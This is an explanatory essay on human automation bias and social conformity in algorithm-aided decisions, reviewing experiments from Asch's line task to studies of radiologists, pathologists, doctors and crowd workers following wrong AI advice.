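# Automation bias and social bias in decisions made with algorithms

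## What automation bias and social bias mean

People who decide with the help of an algorithm can make mistakes because of the algorithm or because of other people. Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office opens a claim that a scoring program has rated as probable fraud. The rating is wrong, and a payslip in the file explains the odd figures behind it. A colleague has already read the claim and endorsed the rating. The reviewer looks through the file and confirms the finding of fraud.

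This mistake has at least two possible causes. The reviewer may have trusted the score and not read the payslip. This would be automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking other available evidence. Or the reviewer may have read the payslip and doubted the score, but accepted it because the colleague had agreed with it. This would be social bias, which here means error caused by moving one's judgment towards that of other people, not prejudice against social groups. Psychologists call any change of judgment or behaviour to match others conformity, whether the result is good or bad. If the colleague had been right, the reviewer would still have conformed, but there would have been no error and therefore no social bias.

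### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow an aid's wrong recommendation although better evidence was available. The reviewer in the benefits office made a commission error. If the program had failed to flag a fraudulent claim and the reviewer had approved it as a result, that would have been an omission error. Researchers looked for both kinds in early flight simulator studies.

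Such errors are harder to count than to define, because people also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the aid. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, uses a strict counting rule from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which includes only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. The rule excludes anyone who misreads the slide with the aid but would also have misread it alone. Because it requires a first judgment for comparison, it can't be applied to reviewers who see the score before reading the file. It also misses most omission errors.

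### Asch's line experiment

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic demonstration of conformity, which involved no machine. Asch sat one real subject among a group of students he had coached beforehand. The groups had seven to nine members, all young men. They looked at a card with one line and a second card with three, and each man said aloud which of the three matched the first. The task was easy. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who answered without pressure erred less than 1% of the time. But on 12 of the 18 rounds, the coached students all gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn.

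Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds. About a quarter of them never did so, while some did so nearly every time. Asch then varied the number of people who contradicted the subject:

| Opponents | Subject's wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 35.2% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 9 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

A single opponent had almost no effect, three had nearly the full effect, and fifteen had no more effect than three. Whether the majority was unanimous mattered more than its size. When one other person gave the true answer, subjects erred only a quarter as often. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter picked a worse line than the majority did.

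The finding has held up, though with somewhat lower error rates. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 recruits and five confederates per group, and found an error rate of 33%. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications, with an average error rate of 25%.

### Two reasons to agree with other people

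Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide.

Researchers still describe these motives with terms from a follow-up to Asch's work. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard defined informational influence as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as an influence to conform with another's positive expectations. People follow others informationally when they take the others' view as evidence of what is true, and normatively when they want approval or want to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing.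 The two influences usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person may say something in company without believing it, or may believe an opponent they don't want to please.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the motives by changing the setting of Asch's task. Their subjects, students at New York University, each made two series of 18 judgments alongside three other people who gave the wrong answers. Subjects who sat face to face with the others and answered aloud made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. Those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, so that nobody could tell who had given which answer, still made 5.92. The experimenters told a third set of subjects, also behind partitions, that they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These subjects made an average of 12.47 errors.

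These numbers suggest that both motives were at work. Asch's control subjects, who judged alone, averaged well under one error, so something other than visible social pressure must account for most of the 5.92. People probably took the others' answers as evidence, though a little pressure probably remained because some subjects had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. The increase to 12.47 looks normative. Seven of the fifteen subjects in the rewarded groups mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the other members, while none of those behind partitions without a group reward did.

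Experiments that paid people for correct answers also illustrate this division. When Franzen and Mader paid for accuracy, errors in judging the lines fell from 33% to 25%, as one would expect if some people had been giving answers they knew to be wrong. They also describe an older experiment by Baron and colleagues, with 90 participants, in which payment cut conformity by about half on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. The increase makes sense if people doing the hard task were unsure of what they saw, because payment gave them more reason to use what the others seemed to know. But the sample was small, and other studies of payment conflict with one another.

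### Why the distinction is not clean

Automation bias is defined by its source, the machine. Conformity is also defined by its source, other people, but its two forms differ by motive. The definitions allow someone to follow a machine for social reasons, or to copy a colleague for the reasons that usually explain reliance on machines. If the reviewer confirmed the fraud finding because the colleague's signature made reading the file unnecessary, the episode looks just like automation bias with a person in place of the program.

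Deutsch and Gerard imagined someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a measuring instrument that has always seemed infallible gives a different answer. That person might well change their mind, through essentially the same process that occurs between people who disagree. But Deutsch and Gerard thought that one could hardly call this normative influence "except in the most indirect sense", since an instrument has no expectations for the person to meet.

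Later research makes this less certain. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review many experiments in which people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers while knowing that they were computers. If people are polite to a program, they may also be reluctant to contradict it, and experiments that replace Asch's coached students with machines test this. Social pressure can also act indirectly, a possibility Deutsch and Gerard left open. Yasseri and colleagues point out that a machine's output can gain authority from the rules of the organisation that uses it. A reviewer whose supervisor asks for a written reason each time someone overrides the score has a social motive to agree with it that doesn't depend on any feelings about the program.

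Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, avoid the problem by redefining the terms. They call influence informational when it follows from the adviser's perceived accuracy, and normative when people give one source more weight than another that is equally accurate. This is very useful because it lets researchers measure both kinds of influence for machines as well as people. But it stretches the meaning of "normative", since the extra weight might come from a wish for approval, but might equally come from participants not believing what the experimenter told them about the advisers' accuracy.

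### Explanations of automation bias

Researchers have offered several explanations, which make different predictions, for why people accept a machine's answer when evidence against it is readily available.

One possible explanation for automation bias is that people accept an aid's answer to save the effort of checking it. If so, they should check less when checking takes more work and more when they care about the outcome. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions and corrected the wrong ones less often when a correction took extra work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is also consistent with this explanation. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers,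 who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and similar studies that did find the bias had much weaker evidence for it. The survey suggests that weak incentives may explain a large part of the earlier findings. That is plausible, but experts differ from crowd workers in knowledge as well as motivation, and we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two protected them.

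Limited attention differs from laziness because a person may fully intend to check and still fail when other tasks take up the capacity that checking needs. If limited attention is the cause, a lighter workload would help a lot and higher stakes only a little. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, researchers disagree on whether cognitive load contributes consistently to automation bias, and results on time pressure also conflict, perhaps because its effect depends on the task.

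People may also believe that the machine is better than they are. In 1992, Lee and Moray identified a trade-off between trust in the aid and confidence in oneself, in which users who trust the automation more than their own judgment tend to side with it. The experiment with 2,784 people also supports this explanation, since participants who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer of its errors. This belief should fade as the aid's mistakes become visible, whereas a person who is saving effort has no particular reason to notice them.

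The last explanation is that reviewers follow the score to avoid blame. They can blame the program if they follow it and are wrong, but if they override it and are wrong, the mistake is theirs alone. If this explains the bias, making people personally answerable for the result should reduce it, even if the aid, the workload and the effort of checking stay the same. This explanation is the closest of the four to normative influence, because the reviewer fears other people's judgment.

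All of these explanations may apply to a single act of reliance. Distinguishing them still matters in practice because a shorter checking procedure would help a reviewer who is trying to save effort but would do little for one who is afraid of being the only person to disagree.

### When following advice is a mistake

Whether following a wrong recommendation was an error of judgment depends on what the person could have known. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a reviewer is right in 70. If the reviewer cannot tell which cases the aid gets wrong, always following it produces 10 mistakes and always ignoring it produces 30. Some of those 10 will look like automation bias to anyone who examines them one at a time. Researchers therefore distinguish overreliance, accepting wrong advice, from underreliance, rejecting correct advice, and a fair assessment has to count both. The reviewer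 in the benefits office can be faulted because the payslip was in the file and would have taken a minute to read.

The same reasoning applies to advice from people, and the task that Zhong and colleagues used lets us calculate the probabilities. Participants played an assistant physician choosing between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis. They saw one symptom, which pointed to the right illness with a probability of 66.7%. They also saw up to three diagnoses by other clinicians, human or AI, each of whom had independent information and was also right 66.7% of the time. The two illnesses are equally likely before any evidence, and by Bayes' theorem each piece of evidence doubles the odds in favour of the illness it points to. If the symptom suggests appendicitis and two clinicians say diverticulitis, the odds are 4 to 2 for diverticulitis, a probability of 67%. If three clinicians say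 diverticulitis, the odds are 8 to 2, a probability of 80%. A participant who sides with the majority against the symptom is conforming, and is right to do so because the majority's diagnosis is more probable.

The calculation holds only if the clinicians are independent. Suppose that in the benefits office the payslip, the score and the colleague's opinion each had a 66.7% chance of pointing to the truth. If the colleague had formed an opinion separately, the odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of fraud. If the colleague had merely read the score and agreed, the agreement would add no evidence, and the odds would be even. A reviewer who treats that agreement as a second opinion counts the score twice. An information cascade occurs when this happens down a line of people, each of whom copies earlier choices and stops adding evidence of their own, and it can occur even if nobody behaves foolishly.

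### Measuring the pull of advice

Most experiments on advice use what psychologists call the judge-advisor design. A person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. Participants who had several AI advisers saw their advice one piece after another. With yes-or-no answers, researchers can only count how often people switch and how their confidence changes. With numerical answers they can measure how far people move. The usual measure is weight on advice:

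weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first answers 100, sees advice of 200 and ends at 160, the weight is (160 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.6, so the person moved 60% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who starts at 100, sees 102 and ends at 106 gets a weight of 3, which is a very poor measure of trust. Researchers handle this by trimming the data, which affects the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants revised forecasts after a recommendation. Excluding gaps of under five units and cutting the ratios off at 0 and 1 gave weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A model fitted to the pooled data gave weights of 0.55 for both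 in the same kind of rounds. Comparing sources within one study is therefore safer than comparing raw weights between studies.

Giving advice a high weight is not in itself a bias. If the person's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither leans consistently in one direction, the best weight on advice is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of both variances. This is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, and 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 when the adviser's typical error is half as large as the person's. People usually give advice less weight than this. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) notes in its literature review that people tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion. They do attend to signs of quality, such as an adviser's track record, experience and confidence.

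The judge-advisor design makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, and commitment strengthens resistance. When Deutsch and Gerard had subjects first write down and sign their own answer, errors in the face-to-face setting fell from 7.08 to 2.52. Errors behind the partitions fell from 5.92 to 3.90 even when subjects wrote their answer on a pad and then wiped it clean. Weights from judge-advisor experiments therefore probably understate how strongly advice influences someone who, like the reviewer, sees it before forming any view.

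### Separating the two biases

A judge-advisor experiment shows that advice changed people's answers, but not why. Researchers can learn more about the reason by changing the advisor's label, comparing public with private answers, and varying the number of advisors.

To change the label, researchers give everyone the same advice but tell some participants that it comes from a program and others that it comes from a person. Any difference in how far the two groups move toward the advice is then due to the supposed source. But a label also changes how accurate people expect the advice to be, so Zhong and colleagues told participants that human and AI clinicians were right equally often. A fuller version also varies the true source. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated game of cooperation with a human or a bot and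 were told, truthfully or not, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage once people knew they were bots. Although the experiment measured cooperation rather than reliance on advice, the same design can separate the effect of what a machine does from the effect of what people think of machines.

Comparing public with private answers can help identify motive. A wish for approval should matter less when nobody will see the answer, but the advice is equally useful as evidence. If the reviewer would confirm the score as readily in a private note as in a meeting with the colleague present, approval is probably not the reason. The comparison cannot distinguish automation bias from informational influence, since both can affect private answers, so it works best together with a change of label. It is also less dependable than it sounds.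 In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) analysed 125 experiments with Asch's line task and found broadly similar conformity in public and in private, although only 15 of the experiments had used private answers. Deutsch and Gerard's rewarded groups suggest one reason, which is that a sense of obligation can influence people even when they answer behind a partition.

The number of advisers helps distinguish the two kinds of influence because they should grow differently. The first adviser brings the most new information, and later ones who agree mostly repeat it. Social pressure should start slowly, since people often disagree with one person but find it awkward to disagree with three. Bond gives a formula for each pattern. In the first, influence is proportional to the number of advisers raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.45, the second adviser adds 37% as much as the first,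 and the third adds 27% as much. The other formula is an S-shaped curve in which one adviser exerts about 23% of the maximum influence, two exert 66% and three exert 90%. Asch's own figures follow an S shape, with the second opponent adding 10 percentage points to the error rate, the third 18 and the fourth 3.

Bond's analysis gives this test only modest support. Among experiments with two or more opponents, a straight line fitted about as well as any curve, and only four of the 125 experiments used a single opponent, where the two shapes differ most. Machines complicate the test further, because several copies of one program that give the same answer are a single piece of evidence. If people yield more to three copies than to one, they have either miscounted the evidence or felt outnumbered, and a researcher cannot tell which from the number of copies alone.

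## Experiments on one person working with an automated aid

Most research on automation bias tests one person working alone with a program, which is the simplest way to exclude the influence of colleagues. Researchers compare the results with those of people who have no aid, better advice, or the same advice from another source. In some studies, trained professionals follow wrong advice more often than not, while in others hardly anyone does. Much of this difference seems to depend on how hard it is to see that the advice is wrong.

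### The NASA flight simulator study

Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a classic experiment of this kind, which she ran with the psychologists Mosier and Burdick. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a computer and flew eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The eight flights contained 100 such events.

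Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and at six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Each of its two functions was therefore 94% reliable, and it handled 88 events correctly. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions but that the other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew to trust the instruments.

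Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, so general carelessness can't explain the aided students' omission errors. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Yet the aided students did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses, with the middle row worked out by subtraction:

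| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 that the aid got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses where it worked and took away about 6 where it failed. People can therefore be better off with an aid that leads them into errors they would not have made alone, provided it fails rarely enough. Per event, students gained 0.13 correct responses when the aid was right and lost 0.52 when it was wrong. At those rates, the benefit would disappear if the aid failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming students relied on it just as much. The total also counts all events equally, but in a real cockpit one missed warning could matter more than a dozen prompt responses to routine events.

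Skitka points out that the aided students' accuracy, 88.67%, almost equalled the aid's own 88%. The match is a coincidence, because the students did not always follow the aid. They got about 5 of the 88 events wrong despite a correct prompt, and got nearly half of the other 12 right despite the aid's failure.

It is less clear why they relied so much on an aid that they knew to be fallible. They underrated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. The aid did not obviously free their attention for other things either, since they tracked the target no better than the unaided students and found the work just as difficult. One clue is that those who agreed, in a questionnaire afterwards, that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more commission errors, with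 a correlation of 0.66. But some may have agreed because they had noticed how much they were leaving to the aid.

The error counts also don't show whether a student who followed a wrong instruction never looked at the gauge, or looked at it and believed the aid anyway.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Professionals might do better than Skitka's students, who were beginners working for course credit. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

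| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, experienced radiologists judged the images much more accurately than inexperienced ones, though even the most experienced misjudged more than half of them. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, a mistake that can send healthy women for unnecessary tests.

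These gaps are large, but we cannot tell from them how much harm the suggestions did. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with reading without AI. If the 12 images were harder than the other 28, the radiologists would have made more mistakes on them anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI system was simulated. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a new AI product, and they might respond differently to a tool they had used for a year.

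Two other studies fill some of these gaps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. In that study, wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked where radiologists looked. The median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that people make at least some omission errors because they do not look properly, rather than because they see the problem and dismiss it.

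### Language-model advice to doctors

The advice in the mammography experiment was a single category. A language model can also give reasons, which could make a mistake easier to spot or more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent and confident wording makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but the studies it reviews did not test this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. Half of the doctors received its recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into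 the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for doctors given the flawed set. Only half of the cases in the flawed set contained errors, so if the errors lowered performance only on those cases, the gap on them was about twice as large.

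Participants did not have to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The model's age matters little here because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A bigger problem is that the comparison group received good advice instead of no advice, so the difference between the groups combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of wrong advice. The trial shows that training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice, but it can't show whether training helped, because every participant had received it.

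Doctors can also rely too little on an automated aid, which is called underreliance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 doctors, some with access to a language model and the others with only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors who had access evidently made too little use of it. Together, the two trials fit better with the view that doctors find it difficult to tell good advice from bad than with the view that they generally trust machines too much.

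Both trials used written cases, as most randomized trials in this field do, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). A written case presents the evidence all at once. In a real consultation, a suggestion can arrive while the doctor is still deciding what to ask, and so may affect which evidence the doctor collects.

### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

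*Stuck on Suggestions* could measure partial movement towards an AI program's advice as well as outright errors, because its task had a numerical answer. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They estimated the same images again after a two-week break, this time with predictions from a real AI program. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round the experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

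To count cases of automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They chose 25% because one type of DNA sequencing requires that share of tumour cells. Under the study's strict rule, automation bias occurred only when an expert switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI led an expert to change a wrong answer to a right one.

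Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, whether or not the number is correct. The researchers measured it by fitting an equation that predicts the aided estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction:

aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

On average, then, the experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own.

An example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose the true figure is 35%. One expert first says 50%, sees an AI prediction of 20%, and settles on 35%, the correct answer. Another first says 30%, sees a prediction of 10%, and settles on 20%. Both moved halfway to the AI's number, so the AI influenced them equally. But only the second expert counts as a case of automation bias, because that expert crossed the 25% line in the wrong direction.

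Having both measures helps when studying time pressure. Automation bias, counted by threshold crossings, was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each time, but the weight participants gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. In the cases of automation bias, final estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

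The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Automation bias, under this definition, could not occur in either case, so the rate must have been higher among the estimates where it could. The 7% is therefore not comparable with the much higher error rates in mammography.

The experts never repeated the task without the AI. People rarely give the same number when they estimate the same image twice, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency close to the 25% line. The anchoring weight may also overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who ignored the AI and looked again would still tend to give an estimate near the truth, and therefore near any AI prediction that was roughly correct. But the experts also moved towards the AI, though less strongly, when its prediction was worse than their own first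 estimate, which is better evidence that it influenced them.

Experience reduced reliance, as it had in mammography. Each step up a four-step scale of professional experience lowered reliance by 0.06 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. But experts who rely less on the AI also benefit less when it is right. The aid helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

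### Dutch experiments that found no automation bias

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in which hardly anyone followed the algorithm. Participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to follow. Half of them read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that human consultants had.

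In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from the algorithm and 11.9% when it came from the consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the third, 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%).

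The civil servants took part in February 2021, just after a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this made civil servants wary of algorithms. As evidence, they report no significant difference between the two sources among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms.

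These results conflict less with the other studies than they appear to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, while Skitka tested whether people with an aid make errors that people without one avoid. Someone who trusts every source of advice too much would show no bias in the Dutch experiments but a large one in the flight simulator. The Dutch participants also didn't have to look for contrary evidence, because it was in the same table as the score. The experiments could therefore detect people dismissing that evidence, but not failing to look for it.

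It isn't clear that following the score was a mistake. The instructions described it as 95% accurate and gave no such figure for the personnel officer. If participants had taken that claim at face value, many of them arguably should have followed the score, and refusing to do so would be underreliance. The evidence against the score was also another person's opinion, so participants who overrode the algorithm were siding with a human evaluator, even though they worked alone. The experiment does not show how much that mattered.

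Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that automation bias appears in aviation and medicine because people there are used to reliable machines, whereas their own participants had little experience of algorithms or had heard bad things about them. This may be part of the explanation, but it does not fit Skitka's flight simulator experiment well. The students in that experiment were new to their aid and underestimated its reliability, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

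In the second Dutch experiment, 12.3% of participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when that teacher had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when the surname was Dutch. The source of the score did not significantly affect this gap. People may therefore accept advice more readily when it matches a stereotype they hold. The evidence is weak, because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test and the civil servants showed the reverse pattern.

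### Do people lack a reason to check?

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and attributes much of the difference to weak incentives among crowd workers. The evidence for this is weaker than the count suggests. The list of nine includes one study twice, while the survey's breakdown by type of participant adds up to ten. In two of those ten, the participants had relevant knowledge but did unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than claims about the present, so the difficulty of the task may also explain part of the difference. Counting studies also ignores their size, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

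Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of motivation in the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Crowd workers compared AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions with tables in company reports, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen group a bonus for accuracy. If crowd workers accept wrong suggestions because they have no reason to check, the bonus should have improved their work, but it had no consistent effect. Perhaps the bonus was too small, and money is a different motive from responsibility for a patient. Still, the result counts against the simplest form of the survey's explanation.

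Participants corrected fewer errors when finding one meant extra work, so some may have noticed a mistake and let it pass to avoid that work, without believing the AI. An outside observer could not distinguish this from misplaced trust.

The survey's explanation also fits poorly with the studies described above. The members of the public in the Dutch experiments came from a commercial online panel and had little more at stake than crowd workers, yet about four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes, which may have removed the least motivated participants. But they used no attention check for the civil servants, who followed the score even less. In mammography, professionals doing a familiar task made errors on most of the images shown with a wrong suggestion.

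How hard the aid was to check fits this pattern better than motivation does. In the Dutch experiments the contrary evidence was in plain view, and between 5% and 12% of participants followed the algorithm. Skitka's students had to look away from a demanding task to check a gauge, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Radiologists had to find the contrary evidence in the image, and their error rates after wrong suggestions ranged from 55% to 80%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that automation bias increases as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied only the effort of checking.

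### What solo experiments leave out

Most of these studies can't show that people treat help from a machine differently from the same help from a person. Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who had no help. The students might have relied just as much on a human assistant who called out the events with the same 12 failures. Of the experiments described here, only the Dutch ones gave some participants the same advice from a human source.

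Working alone does not remove every social influence. Some of Asch's subjects agreed with the majority because they did not want to spoil the experimenter's results, and people in an experiment on AI may similarly assume that the researchers want them to use the tool provided. But the reviewer in the benefits office might have to justify an override to a supervisor, and nobody in these experiments faced similar pressure. If people follow machines partly to avoid blame, experiments without a supervisor will underestimate how often they do so at work.

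Average error rates for individuals are also a poor guide to how well a second person would catch the first one's mistakes. Skitka's next study found that two-person crews made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. The mammography figures suggest one reason. When the suggestion was right, an inexperienced radiologist gave a wrong rating about 20% of the time, so two of them would both be wrong in only about 4% of cases if their errors were independent. When the suggestion was wrong, each would be wrong about 80% of the time, and both would be wrong in about 64% of cases, even if they never spoke to each other.

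## Conformity experiments with machines in place of people

Asch chose a task that people could do almost perfectly on their own, so he could rule out bad eyesight as the reason for their wrong answers. Easy tasks are just as useful for testing whether people conform to machines. People who follow a wrong program on a hard task may think it is more accurate than they are. If they also follow it on an easy task, that explanation is weaker and social pressure becomes more plausible. Researchers have used easy tasks to study responses to AI recommendations and to groups of robots. Others have used harder questions, which make it more difficult to tell pressure from persuasion.

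### Wrong recommendations on easy images

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd workers classified images with recommendations from an AI. The workers could do the task perfectly without help, but substantial percentages of them followed recommendations that were plainly wrong.

*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier report by the same researchers, describes three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. The two reports probably share many participants, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation. Asch's subjects answered wrongly in only 3.6% of rounds when a single person contradicted them. But crowd workers have a reason to hurry, which could raise their error rate without any social pressure.

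The 2023 report also found that workers conformed more to an algorithm than to identical recommendations from humans. Liel and Zalmanson (2020) likewise found in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, a short paper on their first results, that AI advice was highly persuasive, even compared with advice that seemed to come from a crowd. A desire for approval doesn't easily explain this, since a program has no approval to give. Liel and Zalmanson argue that algorithms have legitimacy within workplaces and other social structures, which creates normative pressure. A worker who receives a recommendation as part of the job may see it as the expected answer. The pressure would then come from the employer, as it might for the benefits reviewer.

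Their main evidence is a measure of how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI. In the 2025 report, this discomfort partially mediated overreliance, statistically accounting for some but not all of the effect.

### Whether discomfort proves social pressure

A mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Suppose a cause raises discomfort by an amount *a*, and each unit of discomfort raises the rate of following the AI by *b* when the cause is held constant. Then:

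total effect = direct effect + *a* × *b*

Researchers can randomly assign the cause but not how much discomfort people feel, so the number *b* is only a correlation. Something else may explain both why people feel discomfort and why they follow.

A mediation analysis could attribute conformity to discomfort when the cause was doubt about one's own answer. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, a wrong recommendation makes 30 doubt what they see. All 30 feel uneasy about disagreeing, and 15 of them switch because they now think the AI is probably right. The other 70 feel no unease and keep their answers. The analysis would attribute the whole effect to discomfort, even though all 15 workers switched because of doubt.

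People are less likely to doubt their own judgment on an easy task, but it can still happen. People who classify images perfectly on their own may become unsure when something contradicts them. Some of Asch's subjects quickly decided they were wrong about lines they could see clearly.

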